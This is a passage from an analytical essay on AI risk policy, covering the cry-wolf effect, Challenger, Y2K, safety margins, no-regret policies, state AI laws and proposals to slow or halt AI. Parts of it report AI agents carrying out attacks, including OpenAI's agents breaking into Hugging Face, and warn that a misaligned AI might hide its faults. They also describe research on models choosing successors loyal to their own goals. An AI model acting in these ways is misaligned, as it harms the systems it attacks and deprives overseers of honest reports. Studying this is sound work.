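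If people ignored sirens because they remembered earlier false alarms, their own impression of the false alarm rate should have mattered. They may learn from experience without keeping count, or these counties may differ in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urge considerable caution, and most earlier research had found no cry-wolf effect. In a later survey of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, an area's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take it.

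A single false alarm may cause most of the slowdown in people's responses to later warnings. *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* describes an experiment in which drivers received alerts to move over for an emergency vehicle. Those who had received a false alert responded more slowly to the next alert, but two false alerts slowed responses no more than one did.

Missed dangers also damage trust, but they can make people more cautious. In an online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and her colleagues, people spent points on protection against extreme weather over ten seasons. Those whose forecasts often gave false alarms spent less on protection than people with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed bad weather spent more, even when the forecast was reassuring, because they had stopped believing it. A government that wrongly tells the public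 an AI system is safe could similarly struggle to reassure people about the next one, even if that system is safe.

People seem more willing to forgive a false alarm if the warning was reasonable at the time. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, with several eruptions for which officials gave no adequate warning. The feared eruption did not happen, but people later judged the evacuation justified, whereas the missed eruptions led to lasting criticism.

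It also helps to tell people how likely the danger is. PreventionWeb reports that in an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, false alarms made people less willing to follow weather warnings. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that people were more likely to trust and follow a warning that gave a probability.

### Warnings that are sincere but may be wrong

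These studies are only a rough guide to warnings about AI. People learn within the hour whether a tornado warning was right. Hubinger estimated a more than one-in-ten chance of extinction within a decade. Ten uneventful years wouldn't refute that estimate, because it leaves almost a 90% chance of survival, but many people would still remember it as a false alarm.

Jacob Coxon, the colleague whose resignation preceded that estimate, had warned that AI could kill everyone. His warning received far more attention than the attacks that AI agents had actually carried out that summer. People often assume that such a warning is either true or a trick to win publicity or favourable regulation, but the person giving it can also be sincere and mistaken.

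Warnings of extinction that are sincere but mistaken could still make AI less safe. If journalists and legislators come to think of AI safety as a matter of extinction, and then lose patience with predictions of extinction, they may also ignore well-supported warnings about cyberattacks or biological weapons. Public attention to AI is also scarce. In Gallup's polls, only about half a percent of respondents name AI or advancing computer technology as the most important problem.

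On the other hand, the cyberattacks alone had failed to interest most of the public, and a frightening prediction may bring in people who go on to learn about other dangers. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so the tornado studies can't show that Coxon should have kept quiet. They do suggest that people who warn of extinction should say how likely they think it is and predict something others can check sooner, such as how the next generation of models will misbehave.

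### Whether writing about dangerous AI makes AI worse

A less common worry about public warnings is that language models might pick up bad behaviour from the stories, news and research about dangerous AI in their training text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training small language models from scratch and changing only the text about AI.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most text about AI, along with hostile portrayals of intelligent non-humans such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They trained two more on ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These documents were roughly the length of 40,000 books and made up about 1% of the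 training text.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. One was about whether a model designing its successor would make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether the effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

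| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding a huge number of bad examples raised the rate of bad choices by only six percentage points, and didn't raise it at all in situations the documents didn't cover. A model that picked answers at random would score 50%, so even the worst result is close to chance.

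The filtered model is better evidence for the worry. It made fewer bad choices in both groups, so ordinary writing about AI does seem to affect how these models answer. But the filter removed fiction, news and research together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from serious warnings. The good examples had a larger effect than the filter.

Tice and colleagues then trained all four models to act as assistants. When they also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had learned from good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model that had learned from bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one, perhaps because early exposure makes bad behaviour easier to train away. But some of the harm lasted when the researchers added the bad examples near the end of the initial training.

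Choosing between two written answers is much simpler than working for hours with real tools, and these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The researchers also trained each version only once and left out the reinforcement learning that companies now rely on. The experiment shows that what people write about AI can affect a model's behaviour, but not that warnings are making today's most capable models dangerous.

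It is also a poor reason to stop publishing warnings. AI companies choose their own training text, so they can add good examples without asking anyone else to be silent. In the experiment, adding them lowered average scores on ordinary tests by only two to four percentage points. Many of the examples described an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, and writing such examples requires knowing the dangers.

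### When people get away with it

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped from a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber rings that sealed it had failed in the cold.

Engineers had known for years that hot gas sometimes damaged these rings. The design allowed for no damage, so the first damaged ring, on a flight in 1981, showed that the joint wasn't working as intended. But that shuttle came home safely, and so did later ones with the same problem. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how, each time, engineers and managers examined the damage, found reasons to think the joint would hold, and came to accept a little more damage as normal. She called this the "normalization of deviance". Her account is disturbing because the people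 involved were mostly following the rules, and each decision seemed reasonable in light of the one before.

The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather. They struggled to prove that cold was the problem because they looked mainly at flights with damaged rings, and some of those had launched on warm days. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also considered the flights without damage. Rings had suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights.

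A run of safe flights is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. *Challenger*'s last launch was the shuttle programme's 25th. If every launch had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the first 24 would still have had a 38% chance of all being safe. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, found that some managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers gave figures nearer 1 in 100.

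Whether a near miss should reassure anyone depends on why it wasn't worse. If a safeguard stopped an AI agent from doing serious damage, that is some evidence the safeguard works. If the agent stopped because it wasn't capable enough or happened to have a different goal, a more capable agent might not stop. The summer's attacks by AI agents did no known harm to ordinary people, but that alone is no reason to feel safer.

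### When prevention works

Successful prevention can also look just like a false alarm. In the 1990s many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, and programmers feared these programs would treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing the fault. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people decided the danger had never been real.

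New Year's Day would have been quiet whether the repairs had worked or the danger had been small. A better test is to look at countries that did less. Italy and South Korea spent relatively little and also had few failures, which suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary. But they used some of the same software, so they benefited from other people's repairs. Some of the faults were real, too. Programmers failed to fix a laboratory computer in Sheffield, and it miscalculated pregnant women's ages, so more than 150 of them received the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

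Critics have made similar complaints about precautions against acid rain and the destruction of the ozone layer. Both cases were among the 88 supposed overreactions that Hansen and Tickner checked, and both dangers were real.

If governments slow AI down and no catastrophe follows, supporters will say the slowdown worked and critics will say it was unnecessary. The absence of a catastrophe is consistent with both claims. Findings by inspectors and researchers during the slowdown would be better evidence, especially any fault that would have caused serious harm if developers had carried on.

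### Why a disaster may not cure complacency

People can fail to take a danger seriously even after it has happened, as they have with pandemics. In 2019 a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world's economy. The group estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1–2 per person a year in most countries.

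At $2 for everyone alive in 2019, pandemic preparation would have cost about $15 billion a year, while a pandemic that cost the world 5% of its economy would have cost more than $4 trillion. Preparation would have been worth the money if it prevented one such pandemic every 280 years, even without counting the deaths. If it prevented only a tenth of the economic loss from each pandemic, it would have been worth the money if one occurred every 28 years.

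At least 11 high-level panels and commissions had made recommendations since the flu pandemic of 2009, but governments mostly didn't pay for pandemic preparedness. COVID arrived within months of the 2019 warning, and even after that governments provided only a fraction of the money needed.

The warning was specific and inexpensive to follow, so the people who gave it are hard to blame. A more likely explanation is that voters reward politicians for help during a disaster but not for preventing one. If that is true, an AI disaster might lead to generous emergency spending and then the same neglect as before.

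### Exaggeration or a safety margin

If honest warnings have so little effect, researchers may be tempted to exaggerate. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and knows that legislators tend to halve any estimate they hear. If the researcher says 20%, the legislators will act as if the chance were 10%, because the researcher's exaggeration will cancel out their underestimate.

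Exaggerating a risk to offset complacency works only if everyone is equally complacent and nobody finds out. A legislator who trusts the researcher will act on 20%. People who discover the exaggeration may start dividing such estimates by four and treat the researcher's 20% as 5%. They would then also read an honest colleague's 10% as 2.5%, so the exaggeration would have added a new error without correcting the complacency.

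Exaggerating a risk also fails to address some complacency, because some complacent people already believe the warning. Politicians who had read that a pandemic might kill 50 million people had no reason to think it would be mild. They could believe the warning and still prefer to spend the money on something voters would notice, and doubling the estimate would not have changed that preference.

Engineers, by contrast, deal with uncertainty by stating the expected load and the safety margin separately. If they expect a bridge to carry at most 100 tonnes, they may design it to hold 200, and anyone can see how much caution they have added. If new measurements show that the real maximum is 60 tonnes, they know that the bridge is stronger than it needs to be.

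For a single decision, adding a margin and exaggerating the danger can lead to the same result. In the worked example, the policy costing 2 was worthwhile if the probability of the hard world was above 6.7%. Suppose the honest estimate is 4%. A cautious legislator could halve the threshold to 3.3% and vote yes. If a researcher instead doubled the estimate to 8%, a legislator using the usual threshold would also vote yes.

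The difference appears when people use the same estimate for several decisions. Suppose the honest estimate is 40% and the researcher reports 80%. The higher figure doesn't change the decision on the cheaper policy, which 40% already justifies. But it wrongly persuades the legislator to support the policy costing 20, which needs 67%. If the researcher had reported 40%, the legislator could have added a large margin for the cheaper policy and none for the expensive one.

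A researcher who exaggerates the probability of the hard world out of caution would also make strict policy look less likely to backfire. If strict policy has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in the benign world, and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, the expected loss from backfiring is 6 when the hard world has a 40% probability. If the researcher reports 80% instead, the expected loss appears to be only 2.

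A safety margin can also mislead if nobody understands what it is protecting against. NASA's managers claimed a safety factor of three for the shuttle's O-rings, because in tests a ring had still sealed the joint when the damage was three times as deep as any seen in flight. Feynman objected that the rings weren't supposed to suffer any damage, and that without knowing the cause, nobody could be sure the damage wouldn't go deeper on the next flight. An AI company that allows for three times as much misbehaviour as it has seen would need to answer the same objection.

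## Policies that hold up whichever assumption is wrong

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend AI policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the main assumptions behind them prove wrong. These are known as no-regret policies.

### How this differs from planning for the worst

Someone who plans for the worst case judges a policy by what it would achieve if alignment is hard and AI companies are careless. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's test, the policy must also be acceptable if alignment is easy and the companies are careful. A long slowdown might save everyone if alignment is hard, but it fails the test because it would make sick people wait longer for new medicines even if the danger is small.

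Light policy also fails this test, because it could lead to catastrophe if alignment is hard or the companies are careless. So the test doesn't favour optimists about AI, although two well-known optimists proposed it.

Taken literally, the test is too demanding. Home insurance fails it, because a family whose house never burns down would have been better off keeping the premium. Almost every AI law also does some harm if it proves unnecessary, if only by adding paperwork. A more sensible standard is that this harm should be too small for most people to mind. In the worked example, a measure that does 0.1 units of harm and cuts the risk in the hard world by five percentage points is worthwhile if that world has a probability above 2%. Two legislators who disagree about nearly everything else in AI could both vote for it.

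In another way the test is too easy, because a policy that achieves nothing, such as a pledge nobody keeps, does no harm and so passes. Legislators can use the test to rule out reckless bets, but they still have to work out how much protection the remaining policies would give if alignment is hard.

### Four groups of measures

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative to restricting AI is resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering from it. They sort the possible measures into four groups:

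- strengthening society in general, for example by protecting the free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, through research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical experts in government and international cooperation;
- preparing for AI's dangers directly, with early warning systems, defences against known threats, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers;
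- spreading AI and the authority over it, through competition, open releases of models, wide access for defenders and several regulators instead of one.

They hope that people with very different beliefs about AI can agree on everything except spreading AI and authority. They concede that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, but still recommend spreading both cautiously for now, while preparing to change course.

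That recommendation is a bet on their view that AI will develop much like earlier technologies. It is particularly risky for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A government that regrets having several regulators can merge them, but it can't retrieve a model from everyone who has copied it.

Defences against known threats are easier to support. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking dangerous materials, and helping schools, hospitals and power grids find their security flaws. Most of this would also help against a terrorist or hacker who had never used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have been far better than people at finding software flaws for years. Anyone could download many of these tools, and they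 became a standard part of defence.

If alignment is hard, such defences may not be enough. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, argue that attackers could get a dangerous head start even where defenders would eventually win. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, add that some new weapons may be impossible to defend against. This is a reason to take other measures while still improving resilience.

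Resilience also requires competent government, because many agencies have to pass rules, find money and work together. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government isn't known for this. They had not yet seen concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support. So a legislator who doubts that officials could enforce a slowdown should also have some doubts about resilience. But if officials finish only part of the resilience work, some hospitals are still safer, whereas a partly enforced ban may leave AI development to the people who ignore it.

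### What current laws require

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI, but three states have passed their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the most demanding duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, review it every year and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This last duty is valuable because the summer's incidents happened during internal work and testing.

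Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes that the 72 hours begin when the company determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to think so. A deadline that starts then would not have sped up the discovery of Anthropic's incidents. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company with only $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of that revenue.

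The definition of an incident may also be too narrow. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), losing control of a model counts as an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents are not known to have injured anyone when they broke into Hugging Face, so a similar attack wouldn't qualify on that ground, though another part of the law might cover it. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so officials will learn from them but other developers and the public may not.

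Illinois adds outside audits through SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect at the start of 2027. Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, describes annual audits of safety practices, and The Paypers calls them compliance audits. These are a much lighter requirement than the one in PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026), which describes the law as forcing the largest companies to prove that their systems are safe before release. A company can follow its safety plan perfectly and still release a dangerous model if the plan is bad.

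The European Commission has more power than any of these states. Under the European Union's AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and tell developers to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, roughly a hundred times New York's maximum. The Act's timetable allowed the Commission to start using these powers in August 2026.

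In the White House accord, the six companies pledged to use auditors, set up internal monitoring teams and have a board committee oversee the results, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. A company faces no penalty if it does none of this.

Congress might override some of the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A comprehensive federal law still seems some way off. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that two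 of the three speakers at a December panel didn't expect one within a year.

### Applying the test

The table rates these policies, as well as limits on open-weight models and two proposals for international agreements, in each of the four cases introduced at the start. "Easy" and "hard" refer to alignment, and "careful" and "careless" to the companies. The ratings are rough judgements of how each policy would do if governments enforced it reasonably well.

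| Policy | Easy, careful | Easy, careless | Hard, careful | Hard, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Some paperwork | Helps companies learn from one another's mistakes | Spreads early evidence of danger | Helps if somebody notices the danger |
| Outside audits (Illinois SB 315) | Small expense | Could find safeguards that staff left off | Helps a little | Helps a little, but may reassure people wrongly |
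| New York's RAISE Act | Small expense | Helps, though fines are low | Helps a little | Too weak alone |
| European Commission's powers | Small expense if used sparingly | Can force companies to fix known faults | Can back a careful company's decision to wait | Helps if the Commission acts in time |
| White House accord | Almost harmless | Careless companies can ignore it | Doesn't restrain less careful rivals | Almost useless |
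| Limits on open-weight models | Harm research and competition | Prevent some accidents and misuse | Gain some time | Gain some time |
| Plan A | Delays benefits and might backfire | Safer, but cheaper measures might be enough | Large benefit if the deal lasts | Large benefit if the deal lasts |
| MIRI's halt | Large loss | Safer, but cheaper measures might be enough | Large benefit if enforced | Large benefit if enforced |

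Incident reporting and whistleblower protection come closest to holding up in every case. Whistleblowers are especially useful if companies are careless, because an employee may notice a danger that managers have decided not to investigate. Audits nearly hold up too, but they could do harm if alignment is hard. An auditor might correctly find that a company had run every test it promised, and legislators might wrongly conclude that its model was safe.

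The accord is harmless by itself but would be harmful if legislators treated it as a substitute for law. It works best with careful companies, which would probably have done much of what it recommends anyway.

Limits on open-weight models are the hardest to judge. Kapoor and Narayanan object that such limits burden the companies that make a tool instead of the people who misuse it. They compare the limits to the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which included export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. The courts and later administrations rolled back those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

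But encryption software had no goals of its own. If alignment is hard, a downloaded model could be dangerous even if its user meant well, and its developer could not monitor it or switch it off. Kapoor and Narayanan's better objection is that open models are only months behind the most capable closed ones, so blocking a release may not gain much time. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

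A short delay comes much closer than a ban to holding up whichever assumption is wrong. A developer could give defenders a new model three months before anybody else, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. If the danger turned out to be small, everyone else would just get the model three months later. A government that delays a release can still allow it later, but nobody can undo a release.

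Plan A and the halt fail the test because both would hold back useful AI if the danger was small. Like insurance, they could still be worth it if alignment is likely enough to be hard. How much would be lost in the other cases depends largely on what would happen if alignment turned out to be easier than these policies assume.

### If Plan A proves unnecessary

Plan A is a recommendation from the AI Futures Project that no government has adopted. In it, the United States and China would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They would raise a shared limit on AI's abilities, pause in the mid-2030s when AI was as good as the best human experts, and use those AI systems to work on alignment.

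In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said he and his colleagues give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happened, he would expect roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely.

If alignment proved easier, the countries could raise the ceiling sooner. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that they would go as fast as possible without compromising on safety, and that 2040 is only a guess at when people might be very certain of alignment. This flexibility makes the plan less wasteful than a fixed ten-year pause.

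The plan would also allow many of AI's benefits before 2040. If superintelligence could prevent every death, ten years without it would mean about 620 million deaths, or nearly 8 on the worked example's scale. But AI as capable as the best human scientists might prevent many of those deaths, and Alexander expects a cure for cancer by 2035 under the plan. The loss from delay in the benign world could therefore be much smaller than 620 million lives.

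The more serious problem is that Plan A might make a fairly safe world dangerous. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if an intelligence explosion would have had a 99% chance of killing everyone anyway, making it faster can't do much more harm. But suppose the risk of extinction was only 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented any explosion. If the deal collapsed, the chips that had piled up under Plan A could cause one.

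To discourage cheating, each country would build its data centres where the other could destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. According to the essay, this threat would probably not be credible, because a country that punished a cheat would lose its own data centres too, along with much of its economy.

The essay argues tentatively for limiting the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. If that proved wrong, countries could build more chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips and factories they already had. However, better software is easier to steal, and models that gain ability through new software may be harder to monitor than larger versions of today's models.

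The plan's ceiling can move, but much of what the plan would build to enforce it would be hard to remove. People who reject the plan's assumptions therefore have good reason to oppose it, as thezvi agrees in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

### If the halt proves unnecessary

Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a stricter proposal, an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². The ban's limit is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation. People could still use existing models and develop narrow ones, such as those for self-driving cars. The researchers acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

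The coalition would also ban research on making general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model of a given ability takes a third as much computation each year as the year before. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need less than 10²² in just over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Banning the research slows that decline, but it makes the halt more intrusive, and does more harm if the danger was small.

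Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt once alignment researchers had been solving problems for years, experts agreed on how to align superintelligence, and there were strong protections against misuse. Even if alignment were solved quickly, they expect leaders would want at least several years to deal with unemployment, concentrated power and other problems.

This answer is candid, but it makes the halt a poor choice for someone who wants protection only against misalignment. A country might never deal with unemployment or concentrated power to everyone's satisfaction, so each condition beyond alignment could prolong the halt after the main reason for it had gone.

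A halt would also limit what people could learn, because researchers could study existing models but couldn't check whether a method kept working on more capable ones. Someone who suspected that alignment gets much harder in more capable models would have little reason to change their mind. Plan A would provide better evidence because it allows more capable models, but if control of those models failed, people would learn of the danger by being harmed.

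### Learning before deciding

A legislator doesn't have to choose immediately between strict and light policy. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a project building AGI keep assessing whether it is on track to control systems smarter than people, and stay able to change direction if it isn't. A government can likewise keep assessing progress towards that control and stay able to change its policy.

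A change to the worked example can show the value of this. The hard world now has a 40% probability, and strict policy itself causes a loss of 10. As before, a catastrophe causes a loss of 100, and its chance in the hard world is 60% under light policy and 30% under strict policy. The expected loss is then 24 under light policy and 22 under strict policy, of which 12 comes from catastrophe and 10 from the policy itself.

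The government could instead spend 1 on independent tests, incident reports and the legal power to impose strict policy quickly. After a year, it gets a warning 80% of the time in the hard world and 20% of the time in the benign one. It adopts strict policy only if warned.

| What happens | Chance | Loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard world, warning | 32% | 40 | 12.8 |
| Hard world, no warning | 8% | 60 | 4.8 |
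| Benign world, false warning | 12% | 10 | 1.2 |
| Benign world, no warning | 48% | 0 | 0 |

These add up to 18.8, or 19.8 including the tests. So learning first is better than choosing either policy permanently, even though the tests miss a fifth of the dangers and sometimes raise a false alarm.

Waiting is useful here only because the test results would change the decision. Someone who thought the hard world 95% likely would still think it more than 80% likely after a year without a warning. They would want strict policy whatever the tests found, so the tests would be pointless. This is why people as confident as Yudkowsky and Soares see little reason to wait.

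### When a warning may come too late

Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when AI will gain dangerous abilities. They think governments have to act before a developer trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. Chips would also spread while governments waited, which would make a later halt harder to enforce. Kokotajlo also worries that a misaligned AI might hide its faults.

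In the example, if a quarter of the warnings in the hard world come too late for strict policy to reduce the risk, the expected loss from waiting rises from 19.8 to 22.2, which makes strict policy from the start slightly better. The two policies have the same expected loss when about 23% of the warnings are late.

The government could also impose strict policy at once, run the same tests, and lift the policy if they give no warning. If the first year of strict policy accounts for 2 of its total cost of 10, the expected loss from this option is 20.9.

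| Plan | Expected loss if every warning is in time | Expected loss if a quarter are late |
|---|---|---|
| Light policy permanently | 24 | 24 |
| Strict policy permanently | 22 | 22 |
| Tests first, strict policy after a warning | 19.8 | 22.2 |
| Strict policy first, lifted if there is no warning | 20.9 | 20.9 |

Starting with a strict policy is better than starting with tests if more than about 12% of warnings would be late. But this approach works only if the government does lift the strict policy. If it never did, the expected loss would be 23, worse than under a permanent strict policy without tests, because the tests would add to the loss without changing the policy. The example also leaves out backfire risk, and a pause that officially lasts a year could hold an industry back for longer.

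Governments can make late warnings less likely by counting chips, training inspectors and passing the necessary laws before anyone has decided to use them. Kokotajlo wants engineers to start building devices that could verify an agreement, and he and his colleagues estimate that the initial hardware would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If the danger proved small, this would waste little money, but governments would need firm limits on what else they could monitor.

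Scher and colleagues also describe a way to introduce the halt in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build trust between countries. Many people who oppose a halt could support those early stages, but they would object once a stage required anyone to stop training.

### Loosening the rules

Strict policy is easier to justify if people know what would end it, so the law could name the findings that would tighten or loosen it. For example, a slowdown could ease if researchers correctly forecast the faults of several new models and auditors reliably caught faults that others had planted. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends setting the levels of risk at which a developer must pause, and letting technical staff as well as leaders call an emergency pause. A law could also set the conditions for resuming, so that officials couldn't keep adding tests.

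If none of a government's triggers fits the evidence, an expiry date is a useful backup because supporters of a rule must argue for it again to keep it. Expiry dates matter most for expensive policies such as a general slowdown. An incident reporting law does little harm if it stays in force by accident, and letting it expire might cut off evidence needed to judge other rules.

An expiry date can also create a race, because developers who know when a pause will end may stockpile chips and designs and all start training at once. Raising a limit in small steps would avoid this, and officials could stop if a step went badly.

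Choosing a sensible date is hard when the technology changes so fast. The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", criticising a three-year ban on state rules that appears to come from the FRONTIER Act. The same objection applies to a three-year slowdown, so a government that wants one should plan to review it much sooner.

Somebody also has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and AI companies would gain from a favourable verdict. Regulators have the opposite incentive, because the public would blame them for a catastrophe but rarely for a delayed cure. Keith reports that Utah lawmakers are trying to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. At the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, said that lawmakers must first decide what an audit should measure.

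New York is trying to make the evaluation more independent. A new centre at Binghamton University will test advanced AI systems and help the state review companies' safety frameworks. It has $55 million in donations and capital, so its independence may depend partly on who the donors are and whether it will need more money from them.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. Before seeing the results, a panel of optimists and pessimists could agree on which findings would change their minds. They might still disagree afterwards, but either side would find it harder to dismiss a result it disliked.

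Legislators can also repeal rules before anyone learns whether they were needed. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024, mainly to prevent discrimination by automated systems. In May 2026, with lawsuits from xAI and the US Justice Department still undecided, the state replaced it with a narrower law. The new law omits the duty to take reasonable care and the annual impact assessments (Jones Walker, *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone*, 2026). The original never took effect, so its repeal is not evidence that those duties were useless.

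Competition adds to this pressure. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because its rivals might not stop, and a country slowing AI down may reason the same way. Scher and colleagues accept that world leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the halt and building superintelligence themselves. If they abandoned it, the rules would end because a rival had cheated, even if nobody was closer to solving alignment.
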